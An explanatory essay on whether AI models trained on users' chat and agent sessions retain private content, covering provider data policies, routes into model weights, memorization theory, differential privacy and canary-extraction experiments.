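# Can a model learn from private user sessions without retaining them?

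## What providers promise and how a private session reaches a model

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding agents train new models partly on what customers typed into earlier ones. They say the models learn general skills from this text without retaining private information. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* that its models are "built to learn about the world, not about private individuals." This promise assumes that training can keep the method in a conversation and discard the data. Whether it can depends on how the company trains its models and on what counts as retaining data.

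A session is one user's conversation or agent run with an AI product, including uploaded files and the model's replies. In one hypothetical session, a user pastes in code that contains an API key, a secret string that gives software access to a paid account. She later asks whether a numb hand could be an early sign of multiple sclerosis, then tries out an unpublished idea for a proof. Some months later, the company trains a model on the session. The model has nothing useful to learn from the key, so the company loses nothing by discarding it. The medical exchange can help the model learn to answer medical questions, and it is private only to the extent that it identifies her. The idea for the proof is harder to handle because the method is itself the private data, so the company cannot follow the rule "keep the method, discard the data."

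A session can also include material that the user never typed and may never have read. For example, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps their user connects.

### Training and weights

A language model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that fix how it behaves, and of code that uses them. The code splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes from the tokens so far a probability for every possible next one. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss:

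loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A token that the model gave a probability of 1 in 100 adds 4.6 to the loss, but only 0.7 if training raises that probability to 1 in 2. The training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with more text. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes its datasets as containing trillions of tokens and lists information from users among the sources.

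The training program adjusts the model's weights to make the training text more probable. It has no separate step for storing sentences, but if it makes one sentence probable enough, the model can reproduce it. Memorization is the encoding of particular training examples in the weights, beyond what the model would have learned from other data.

Providers first pretrain a model on a huge body of general text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of chosen material, such as model conversations or people's preferences between replies. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that fine-tuning alters the same weights that encode knowledge and skills, so it is not a removable filter over a neutral core. Lin also points out that the weights stay fixed while people use the model. A key pasted into a chat can therefore reach the weights only if the provider later trains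 on the session.

### Five routes into the weights

OpenAI says it may train on users' content, but it does not specify on its help pages which training methods it uses on that content. These methods differ a good deal in how much of a session they expose to training.

The most direct method is imitation. The company turns the transcript into training text and trains the model to predict it, token by token. If the loss covers the user's words, the model learns directly to predict the API key. If it covers only the assistant's replies, the model can still learn the key, because an assistant that corrects a piece of code will often return the whole piece with the key in place.

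A session takes a less direct path to the chat model when the company trains on human ratings. A paid rater, or the user, marks one reply as better than another, and the company trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such judgments. A common formula sets the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward model's score. The company then trains the chat model to produce replies that score well. The session text shapes the reward model directly but affects the chat model only through these scores, unless the company also reuses the user's messages as prompts in the chat model's training. Separately, the session is exposed to any raters who read it.

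Users also rate replies without meaning to, by what they do next. A programmer accepts a suggested edit or deletes it, and a provider can count the first as a reward and the second as a penalty. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published accounts of reinforcement learning from user behavior. In a simple version of the method, each update to the weights is proportional to

(reward − average reward) × gradient of log p(reply | conversation)

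The reward is a single number and carries almost no private information. But the formula also includes the reply and the conversation, and a good reward makes that particular reply more probable in that particular context. A company that says its model learns "only from whether users accepted the answer" has described the reward but left out the reply and the conversation.

A company can also have a model rewrite the session, for example as a textbook exercise or a conversation with invented names, and train on the rewrite. In *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, OpenAI writes that it may use information and its own models to generate synthetic prompts and other training material, and that synthetic data may support more private ways of building models. How private the result is depends on what the rewrite keeps. A competent rewrite drops the key, but it may well keep an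 unusual combination of symptoms, age and occupation. It will probably also keep the idea for the proof, since that idea is what made the session worth rewriting.

Aggregate statistics carry the least information from a private session to a model. For example, a provider counts how often users repeat a question after an answer about tax law, finds the rate too high, and commissions new training material on tax law from its own writers. Each session is protected because it changes a count by only one. This protection fails only when the groups are small, because a count for a category containing one session describes that session.

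One session can travel by several of these routes, and a company that closes one of them has not thereby closed the rest.

### Logs and product memory

Much of what users take for a model's memory is stored outside the weights. Lin distinguishes three places where information can be: the weights, the context (the text the product gives the model for the current reply), and external stores such as databases and logs. A provider can keep a log of a session without training on it, then use it for training later.

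Product memory is another external store. ChatGPT saves short notes about a user and adds them to later conversations, so if it mentions the numb hand next week, it is probably drawing on a saved note. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes from the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated them. Users had asked for 4% of the notes, and ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. However, the researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they would have missed requests worded differently. About 28% of the notes contained personal data as the law defines it, and 35% of the participants had notes containing health information, although OpenAI's stated policy is not to save sensitive information unless the user asks. These privacy figures are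 approximate because GPT-4o labeled the notes, and it agreed with human annotators 74% of the time on a sample of 100.

A user can read these notes and delete them. Deleting one changes no weight in any model.

### What the rules allow

OpenAI's help center page *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains when the company trains on user content. OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, unless the user opts out. Opting out excludes new conversations from training, but not earlier ones. If a user who has opted out rates a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. The version of the page dated March 13, 2026 contains no warning about this. Temporary Chat conversations are not used for training. Codex has a separate setting for training on full environments, which the ChatGPT setting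 does not affect.

OpenAI reverses the default for its business products and for the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. It trains only on what an organization has chosen to share. The default for the same pasted key therefore depends on which account the user had open.

OpenAI has different retention rules for deleted chats and training data. It removes deleted chats within 30 days, with legal and safety exceptions, according to *Is ChatGPT Safe?* (Carter, 2026), a consumer guide that summarizes the company's rules as of December 6. OpenAI sets no fixed period for training data, which it keeps "only for as long as reasonably necessary", and it periodically reviews whether it still needs the data. The 30-day rule therefore doesn't guarantee that deleting a chat will also remove a copy already in a training set.

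Like ChatGPT, most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default, according to Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the products that collect conversations to improve their responses, and explains how to opt out. Google also trains on activity outside its chatbot. Earlier in 2026, it introduced a policy requiring users who wanted to keep their search history to let the company train on it. On November 30, it announced a separate opt-out for Search, Maps and Shopping, to arrive "over the coming months", according to Bot Mutiny's *Google AI Training Opt-Out for Search History* (2026). Like OpenAI's opt-out, it applies to future activity.

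These settings are company policy, and companies can change them. In late October 2026, OpenAI emailed users of Daybreak Blue that it would train on their sessions from November 29. Daybreak Blue gives vetted security specialists access to hacking-related abilities that OpenAI does not release to everyone. Its users must switch on a stricter form of account protection, which automatically turns training off, and OpenAI had not previously trained on their sessions. The news site The Decoder published a screenshot of the email, and *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes it as saying that the company would use the sessions "even when the 'improve the model for everyone' setting is off." OpenAI said the purpose was to improve safeguards against cyber misuse. The plan covered only personal accounts and exempted business and enterprise customers.

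Security researchers objected because their sessions can contain unrepaired flaws, often in the systems of clients to whom they owe confidentiality. OpenAI sent the first email on October 30 and promised a separate opt-out within hours, according to AI Founders' *OpenAI's Daybreak Blue U-Turn Shows the Toggle Was Never Your Contract* (2026). When Cornelißen wrote on November 1, the company had not explained how the opt-out would work, and it reserved the right to use sessions flagged in a security check for safety purposes. An unrepaired flaw is a particularly hard case for the promise because, as with the idea for a proof, the general lesson and the confidential fact may be the same few lines.

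### Five senses of "retain"

These settings determine which sessions enter training, but not what a model keeps from them. For a trained model, "retain" can mean at least five things.

| Sense | What remains | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The record is kept | A copy of the session in logs, backups or a training dataset | Search the company's storage |
| The text can be extracted | Weights that can yield the session's own words | Prompt the model, for instance with the opening of the session, and look for text that it would not have produced without training on it |
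| Membership can be inferred | A statistical trace of the session's presence in the training data | Compare the model's loss on the session with its loss on similar text from outside the training data |
| The content can be elicited | Private facts or ideas that the model can express in other words | Ask questions that turn on the private content, and put the same questions to a model trained without the session |
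| The session had influence | Any difference at all in the finished model | Train repeatedly with and without the session, and compare the resulting models |

These tests work differently for the three private items in the example. A key of 32 random hexadecimal characters has 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible values, so a model that outputs the right one did not guess it, though the key may also have appeared elsewhere in the training data. Reproducing a sentence about a numb hand is much weaker evidence, because thousands of people have written nearly the same one. Searching for matching text is the wrong test for the idea, because the model could propose the same line of proof without repeating any of her words. Only a comparison with a model trained without the session would show where the idea came from.

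Influence is the broadest sense of retention that concerns the weights. If a session made no difference to the finished model, nobody can extract it, infer that it was in the training data or elicit its content from that model. But a session may shift the weights a little without leaving anything a tester could recover, and a failed extraction shows only that the tester's prompts did not work. Whether a company stores a record of the session is separate from whether the session affected the weights. The company can delete every log of a session that has already shaped its model, or keep a log for years without ever training on it.

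A promise can therefore be true in one sense and false in another. OpenAI writes that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on." This is a fair description of the file that holds the weights, which contains numbers and no transcripts. It may still be possible to extract training text from the model, however, and on the same page OpenAI says that it removes duplicates from its data "to reduce the risk of repeating training data", which implies that the risk exists. OpenAI also trains its models to decline requests for private information about real people, but this changes how a model answers ordinary questions without ensuring that the information is absent from its weights. The company also tries to remove personal identifiers from training sets, a form of de-identification. That might protect the user with the numb hand, but it would not protect her proof,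 which is valuable even without her name attached. A company could delete her session, pass every extraction test and still release a model that gives her idea to a stranger. This possibility became the subject of a public dispute in 2026 over OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

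## What theory says a learner must retain

A better training algorithm could mostly learn from common material in a session without retaining the particulars. For rare material, theorists have proved that on certain tasks no algorithm can do this without losing accuracy, so retention is not always a flaw of careless training. These tasks are much simpler than conversation, so how far the proofs apply to a chatbot depends on what they leave out.

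### Rare cases and single examples

Suppose a company has 10,000 programming questions with answers, and 1,000 of them each concern a software library that appears nowhere else in the set. Half of these libraries are still in modest use, and each will come up in about one of every 10,000 future questions. The other half are abandoned, and nobody will ask about them again. The learner cannot tell from a single question which kind a library is. If it ignores all 1,000, it will be unable to answer about 5% of future questions (500 × 1/10,000). To answer those, it has to remember all 1,000 answers, including the 500 that will never be useful.

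Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this argument into a theorem. Feldman wanted to explain why image classifiers fit their training labels almost perfectly, including wrong labels and outliers, when under textbook theory they should not fit these exactly. He models the data as a mixture of many groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few groups are common, but a long tail of others are so rare that the training set contains at most one example of each. A training example with no others from its group is called a singleton.

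The paper also gives an exact measure of how far a model has memorized the label of example i:

mem(i) = Pr[model trained on all the data gives i its label] − Pr[model trained on everything except i gives i that label]

A score near 1 means that the model took the label from that one example and could not have inferred it from the others. The theorem then sets a price on failing to fit singletons:

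expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

Here τ₁ is the expected share of future cases that come from a single group, given that the group appeared exactly once in training. If many groups have a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, τ₁ is also of the order of 1/n, and ignoring the groups that appeared once adds a large total error. If hardly any groups are that rare, τ₁ is negligible and ignoring them adds almost no error.

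Feldman calculates this for a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their group, and each of these that the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/50,000 to its expected error. A learner that guessed their labels at random among ten classes would get nine in ten wrong, which would raise its expected error by at least 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points. The lowest achievable error in this setting is about 15%.

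Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later tested the idea on standard image collections. Removing the memorized examples from the training data significantly reduced accuracy. For some of these examples, they also found a similar-looking, equally unusual test image that the model became much more likely to misclassify.

### When the learner must keep the whole example

A label contains little information, and a model could memorize the answer to a rare question without keeping anything private from the session around it. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument that memorization can be necessary from labels to entire examples.

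One of their tasks is a simplified version of next-token prediction. Each group has its own reference string of d random bits. A training example consists of the group's number and the opening of its string, cut off at a random length, with a small chance that each bit has been flipped. At test time, the model gets another such opening and has to predict the next bit. The flipped bits are noise specific to one example and don't help with any other example from the group.

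The theorem measures retention in bits. Let X be the training set, X_S the singletons in it, M the finished model and P a complete description of the task, including every reference string. H(X_S | P) is how uncertain someone who knows P still is about the singletons. I(X; M | P) is how much the model tells that person about the training set. With equally common groups and as many examples as groups, about 37% of the examples are singletons. Any algorithm whose error approaches the lowest achievable then satisfies

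I(X; M | P) ≥ (1 − o(1)) · H(X_S | P)

where o(1) shrinks to zero as the problem grows. The observer already knows all the reference strings, so what remains to find out is mostly the noise. The model contains nearly all of that too.

The proof treats training as a message between two people. Alice holds a training example, say the first 600 bits of a string. Bob holds the first 212 bits and must name bit 213. Alice may send him one message, the model, and she has to write it before she knows where his question stops. If Bob is nearly always right when Alice's string is long enough, her message must contain nearly every bit she has, because his question could have been about any of them. In the version without noise, Brown and colleagues show that the message carries at least

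(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2s)) bits

where s is how far the error exceeds the lowest achievable, and h(p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. For d = 999, an average example holds 500 bits. A learner within one percentage point of the lowest achievable error must keep at least 429 of them.

A learner retains noise for the same reason it retains dead software libraries. It cannot tell from a single example which bits were flipped, and would need more examples from the same group to find out. The paper's other task is to sort records into clusters when only a few of each record's d features matter. Here too, an accurate model must retain a constant fraction of all the information in the training set, and most of what it retains is irrelevant to the sorting.

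These are bounds on information, which the weights might hold in a form that nobody can read out. But Brown and colleagues used simple attacks to recover over 97% of the singletons' bits from small models trained on artificial cluster data.

### How far this applies to language models

The theorems apply only to a learner whose error is close to the lowest its data allows. A company does not know that lowest error for conversation, and it may accept somewhat worse performance on rare questions. If it does, the proofs don't show that its model must retain them. The number of examples also matters, because singletons become scarce once there are a few times more examples than groups, and disappear with enough data.

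The assumption that fits language worst is that the groups are largely unrelated. Brown and colleagues make them independent, and Feldman's argument holds only if a learner cannot predict the labels from the remaining data. But text about one rare disease closely resembles text about another, and a model trained on the medical literature needs to learn less from any one patient's session. Brown and colleagues call independence a significant simplification. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it, provided that examples mix useful and irrelevant information and the learner cannot tell them apart.

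The earlier question about the numb hand meets that last condition, since one case is not enough to tell whether the user's occupation is a clue to the diagnosis or just a detail that identifies her. The API key does not meet it, because a filter can recognize a key by its form.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far these results extend to more typical datasets. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) suggest how they might apply to language models. A language model classifies contexts by their next token and represents similar contexts as nearby points. Natural text should therefore form clusters, many of them small, and deciding whether a new context belongs to a rare cluster is the kind of problem the theorems cover. The analogy is plausible,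 but nobody has proved such a theorem for a commercial chatbot. Retention may also help more than the simple tasks suggest, because a model can combine memorized rare examples to handle new cases (*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, 2025).

### More examples, less retention

Brown and colleagues proved their strongest results for groups with a single example. In a 2025 paper, Feldman and colleagues studied what happens as examples accumulate. They measured excess memorization, the information a model holds about its training examples beyond what it has learned about the general pattern. In one task, each point has d coordinates, and the learner has to tell points scattered around an unknown center from points scattered around the origin. Any learner that does clearly better than chance must memorize on the order of d/n bits from n examples, and simple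 algorithms come close to that minimum as long as n is below about √d.

For d = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this means 10,000 bits with one example, 1,000 with ten and 100 with a hundred. These are totals for the whole training set, so with a hundred examples the best learner keeps about one bit of each. In a version of the clustering task from Brown and colleagues, the minimum falls much faster, as d/2^(2n), so each additional example cuts it to a quarter. Feldman and colleagues conclude that in the task with the unknown center, more data is the only way to reduce memorization while maintaining accuracy.

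"Keep the method, discard the data" has a close counterpart in Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. They prove that the information a model holds about its training set divides exactly into three parts:

information about the training set = rules learned + atomic facts remembered + excess memorization

An atomic fact is one that no rule implies, and excess memorization here means retained information about which examples happened to be in the training set. Atomic facts are awkward for privacy because they include details such as someone's home address or diagnosis. A model can reproduce these only if it has memorized them, and this scheme counts that as knowledge of the world. A company could therefore train away all the excess memorization and still have a model that contains many private facts.

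Rules and facts compete for the same limited capacity. To recognize every true fact while accepting at most a share β of the plausible false ones, a model needs at least log₂(1/β) bits per fact, which is 6.6 bits for β = 1%. In small synthetic experiments, Xu and colleagues found that larger models eased the competition, which suggests that limited capacity will not protect privacy by making a model drop private facts in favor of rules. They did not measure the three parts directly, and they assumed in their proof that rules and facts are independent.

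### Differential privacy

The theorems above set a minimum on what certain learners keep. Differential privacy (DP) sets a maximum on how much one record can change the result of training. Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set V of possible finished models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ V] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ V] + δ

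*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) gives the definition in this form. V might be the set of all models that correctly complete the user's API key from its first few characters. The user's record can multiply the probability of getting such a model by at most 1.11 at ε = 0.1, and by at most 7.39 at ε = 2. δ is a small extra allowance, such as one in a million. Companies meet the limit mainly by adding random noise during training.

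*The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes differential privacy as a way of "learning nothing about an individual while learning useful information about a population." Its example is a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who reads the study may raise a smoker's premiums. But the study would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's record, so differential privacy does not count this effect as a leak. *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) makes the same comparison in terms of belief. It defines the guarantee as observers drawing nearly the same conclusions if one person's data were missing. The guarantee cannot be that observers learn nothing, because a useful study has to change what people believe.

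Suppose an observer knows every other record in the training set and thinks it equally likely that a certain session was or was not in it. Then she examines the model. By Bayes' rule, her odds change by the ratio between the probability of getting this model with the session and the probability of getting it without. Differential privacy limits that ratio to e^ε, ignoring δ, so

odds after ≤ e^ε × odds before

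At ε = 2, even odds become at most 7.39 to 1, which is a probability of 7.39/8.39, or about 88%.

| ε | Largest change in odds | Highest belief, starting from 50% | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 times | 88.1% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 times | 99.3% | 60.0% |

These are upper bounds, and a real observer may learn far less. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that the change in an observer's belief is a better measure of a release's risk than the final belief. An observer who goes from 85% to 88% sure that a record was included has learned little from the model.

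The values of ε and δ can be interpreted only once we know what counts as a record. According to *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025), real deployments often count everything from one user, or from one user on one day. A company could instead promise ε = 0.1 per session. If a user contributes 50 sessions, replacing one can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e^0.1, so replacing all 50 can change it by up to e^5, or about 148. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) lists this property, known as group privacy, among the basic features of the definition. An observer who starts from even odds can reach at most 52.5% certainty about any one session but 99.3% about the user's whole history, so a guarantee that sounds strict per session can give a regular user almost no protection. The δ grows even faster, by a factor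 of about 1,400 over the same 50 replacements.

### Shared and single-source methods

Group privacy weakens the promise to that customer, but without it a model under differential privacy could not learn from a crowd. Let p₁ be the probability that the finished model can produce a certain method if one user's data was in training, and p₀ the probability if it was not. Feldman's memorization score is a difference between two probabilities of this kind. Differential privacy requires that

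p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀ + δ

Suppose 5,000 users all show the model the same debugging trick. Removing any one of them leaves 4,999, so p₀ and p₁ can both be close to 1 and the inequality holds even at a very small ε. Now take the user with the unpublished idea for a proof, and suppose a model trained without her data would produce it with a probability of one in a million. If the company guarantees ε = 2 per user, training on her data can raise this to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. No training procedure could reliably teach the model her idea and keep the guarantee, because the guarantee limits how much her data can change the probability that the model produces it. A model therefore can't learn a method that comes from only one user without retaining what that user contributed.

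The same inequality gives the minimum number of users a method must learn from. To raise the probability from one in a million to one in two, k users must satisfy kε ≥ ln 500,000, which is about 13.1. That takes at least 7 users at ε = 2 and at least 132 at ε = 0.1, again ignoring δ. Actual training may need many more. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealized generator that sees strings from an unknown language and must learn to produce new valid ones. It proves that this remains possible under differential privacy for every countable collection of candidate languages, but privacy can greatly increase the number of examples needed. For some collections of n languages, one example is enough without privacy, while a private generator needs on the order of n/ε. With 1,000 languages and ε = 0.1, that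 is on the order of 10,000 examples.

The definition counts the records that contain an idea, regardless of where the idea came from. If the guarantee is ε = 0.1 per session, one mathematician who works on the same proof in 132 sessions can supply the minimum number of records alone. If it is ε = 0.1 per user, a firm whose 200 engineers all use one confidential technique can also reach the minimum. To protect the firm, the company training the model would have to count the whole firm as one contributor, and the model would then learn correspondingly less from the firm.

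Any such limit reduces accuracy on rare cases first, as Feldman points out, because a model under a tight limit cannot memorize singletons. *On the Dichotomy Between Privacy and Traceability in ℓp Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Voitovych, Haghifam and colleagues, 2025) studies a standard class of fitting problems and counts a training example as memorized if someone can identify it from the learner's output. To get below a certain level of error, every learner that uses its data efficiently must memorize a constant fraction of its examples. Above that level, differentially private algorithms can solve many of these problems without memorizing any examples.

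*Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025), by contrast, shows how to replace a learner that memorizes with a compressed one that does not and has comparable generalization error. In this branch of the theory, generalization error usually means the gap between performance on training data and on new data, so a comparable gap does not guarantee comparable accuracy. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude that all good learning requires memorization.

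### Whether the model would have found it anyway

A company accused of learning a user's method can reply that its model might have found the method without her. Differential privacy accounts for this possibility with p₀, the probability that the model would have done so. If p₀ is 40%, the model may produce her proof often without a breach, just as the study may conclude that smoking causes cancer whether or not a particular smoker took part. She may lose credit for her idea, but leaving her session out of training would not have reliably prevented that. As models get better at research, the company's reply will be true more often.

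But the defense depends on how large p₀ is, and "might have" is true even if p₀ is one in a million. People can also easily overestimate p₀ in hindsight, because a proof that looked out of reach can seem obvious once they have read it. The company can estimate p₀ only through the comparison described earlier, with a model trained without her session.

The comparison must also give both models the same number of attempts. Suppose her session raises the chance of success in a single attempt from one in a million to one in 10,000. Someone who tries each model once will almost certainly see both fail and conclude that the session made no difference. Over 10,000 independent attempts, the model trained without her data has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, and the model trained on it has about a 63% chance. A per-user guarantee of ε = 2 applies to all 10,000 attempts taken together,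 so it would have kept the second probability below about 7.4%, plus δ.

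## Controlled experiments on what models retain from imitation and from reward

A company can rarely tell how likely its model would have been to produce a user's idea without training on her session. Researchers avoid this problem by adding an invented secret, called a canary, to the training data. If the canary is a random nine-digit number, they know that a model trained without it has a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it.

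### Planted secrets and exposure

The method comes from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*. They took a fixed phrase such as "The random number is", completed it with random digits, and added the sentence to a model's training data. After training, they ranked every possible completion by the probability the model gave it. The exposure of the canary is

exposure = log₂(number of possible completions) − log₂(rank of the planted one)

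Nine digits allow a billion completions, so exposure can be at most log₂(10⁹), or about 29.9. A canary has this exposure if the model ranks it first. At rank 1,000, its exposure would be 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9. Without any memorization, a typical canary would rank in the middle, for an exposure of 1. Each additional point halves the number of guesses needed to find the canary by trying completions in the model's order.

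In one run, the planted number was 281265017. The model ranked it first and gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, 281265117. But the model's most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a user who simply let it finish the sentence would have got a different number. To recover canaries, Carlini and colleagues wrote a search that follows the most probable openings first. It needed about 100,000 queries, where trying every number would have taken a billion. Across many models, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. (The estimates come from a fitted curve and can exceed the true maximum.)

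This model had about 600,000 parameters and was trained on 5 megabytes of financial news. It was too small to store all that text, yet it memorized a number that appeared there only once, though training went through the text many times. Too much training did not cause this. In a run on a smaller sample, exposure peaked when the model predicted new text best, and more training did not raise it.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for secrets that nobody had planted. They trained models on the emails of individual Enron employees and extracted three of ten credit card and social security numbers. By contrast, they found little memorization in Smart Compose, a Google feature that finishes sentences in emails and was trained on the emails of millions of users. A canary that appeared once among about a billion sequences left no measurable trace, and even one that appeared 10,000 times reached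 an exposure of only 10, far too low for extraction.

### What makes a secret stick

Repeating a secret raises its exposure, but repetition alone is not enough. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, an OpenAI study, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models to polish rough emails. Each canary was an email whose polished version ended in a four-digit code. The loss covered the assistant's reply but not the user's message.

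The researchers left the code in some of the rough drafts and blanked it out in others. Models given drafts with the code learned to copy it, and they failed to recall it when the researchers later removed it from the prompt, even if it had appeared many times in training. Models given the blanked-out drafts had to link the code to the sender's name and other details of the email, and they could later recall it reliably.

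This makes the pasted API key safer in one respect. When an assistant returns corrected code with the key in place, the key is already in the user's message, so training on the reply mostly teaches the model to copy. But if the loss also covers the user's message, the model can lower its loss on the key only by memorizing it, because nothing earlier in the session predicts it. Redaction could have the same effect if a filter removes the key from the user's message but misses it in the reply, because that creates the kind of example these models memorized best.

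Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, found a similar pattern when the answer followed from a rule. They invented files on job applicants and trained models to give each applicant's portal number, which a hidden rule computed from six details in the file. When the rule was simple, the models learned it within a few passes over the data and memorized almost nothing. When it was too complicated for them to learn, they memorized which number belonged to which applicant. A session is therefore most at risk of being memorized where its content is hard to predict from anything else.

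Memorization also kept rising after the models stopped improving on new text, up to about ten times as many epochs. Stopping when performance on new text was best prevented much of this memorization, but helped least with rare details in otherwise predictable text. The usual stopping rule is based on average loss, which a few phone numbers hardly affect.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues then tried to train against memorization. They split the records in half, trained a reference model on one half, and trained a second model on the other with a penalty whenever it gave a token much more probability than the reference model did. Patterns that appear in both halves incur no penalty because both models can learn them, but details from a single record do. On student essays and clinical cases, this brought memorization close to the level of an untrained model with little loss of performance. Of the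 methods in these experiments, it comes closest to a training rule that keeps the method and discards the data. But it assumes that each secret appears in only one half, and good scores on four memorization tests are a weaker guarantee than a mathematical limit on memorization.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) varied the strength of a loss term that pushes a model to be more confident in its training text. Strengthening the term improved accuracy on questions planted in the training data but barely changed it on others. As the term got stronger, accuracy on the planted questions rose about twice as steeply in their largest model, with 27 billion parameters, as in their smallest, with 82 million. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, whose models in this comparison had at most 1.4 billion parameters, found no consistent effect of size when training stopped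 at the best point. The two results could both hold if larger models can memorize more and the training schedule determines how much of that capacity they use.

The trace a canary leaves can also depend on the other canaries in the training run. In one of the OpenAI experiments, canaries that appeared twice left a clear trace when others in the same run appeared up to 64 times. When every canary appeared twice, the trace disappeared. A private record's exposure can therefore depend on what else the company trains on, so it is risky to judge real sessions by a few canaries.

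Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a canary appearing a few times near the end of training can leave a stronger trace than one appearing much more often near the beginning. Companies usually train on conversations during fine-tuning, after most of the model's other training, so sessions may be among the last text the model learns from.

A company might hope that later training would overwrite a rare secret. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, give some reason to doubt this. They studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. The loss on passages that a finished model could recite separated from the loss on other passages within the first 1% of training. To find out why, the researchers broke down the effect of each part of a weight update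 on a passage:

change in loss = −(sensitivity of the loss to the weights) × (size of the update) × cos(angle between them)

An update with a positive cosine makes the passage more probable, and one with a negative cosine pushes the model toward forgetting it. Updates from other text had a negative cosine for memorized passages that appeared more than five times in the training data. Other text kept overwriting these passages, and repetition kept restoring them. The cosine was close to zero for memorized passages that appeared five times or fewer, so other text left them mostly undisturbed.

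However, the researchers chose only passages that the finished model could still recite, which excluded rare passages it had forgotten. They also used only 32 passages of each kind. The experiment shows that a model can retain a rare passage without repetition, but not how often this happens.

### How much a model can hold

Every model has a limit on how much it can memorize. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it by training small models on random text. Random text has no pattern to learn, so any fall in the loss must come from memorization. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. To find how many of these a model had memorized, they subtracted the bits needed to encode the sequence with the model's help:

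bits memorized = 704 − (−log₂ of the probability the model gives the sequence)

As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the total amount memorized rose and then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the setup. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits with random labels. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models with at most 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to a commercial model is an extrapolation.

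Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, the sizes that Morris and colleagues give for one well-known recent model:

capacity = 8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 2.88 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

capacity per training token = 2.88 × 10¹⁰ / 1.5 × 10¹³ ≈ 0.0019 bits

The capacity limit applies to the total the model memorizes and doesn't protect any particular record. A session of 1,000 tokens gets an average share of about 2 bits, while an API key of 32 random hexadecimal characters contains 128, but the model could still store some keys in full. If it memorized nothing else, the same capacity could hold 225 million complete keys. If the training text consisted of 15 billion pieces of 1,000 tokens, 1.5% of them could each have a key stored in full, and the average would still be about 2 bits. Even at 0.78 bits per parameter, there would be room for 49 million keys.

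Training also would not spread the capacity evenly. A common sentence takes up little of it because other text already makes the sentence probable, while a sentence with unusual details, which are often private, takes up more.

In fine-tuning, a model can have enough capacity to memorize all of its training data. Suppose the company fine-tunes the same model on 100,000 sessions of 1,000 tokens each. Typical text contains about one bit per token that a language model cannot predict, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by the AI researcher John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab. Memorizing every session perfectly would then take about 100 million bits, or 0.35% of the model's capacity.

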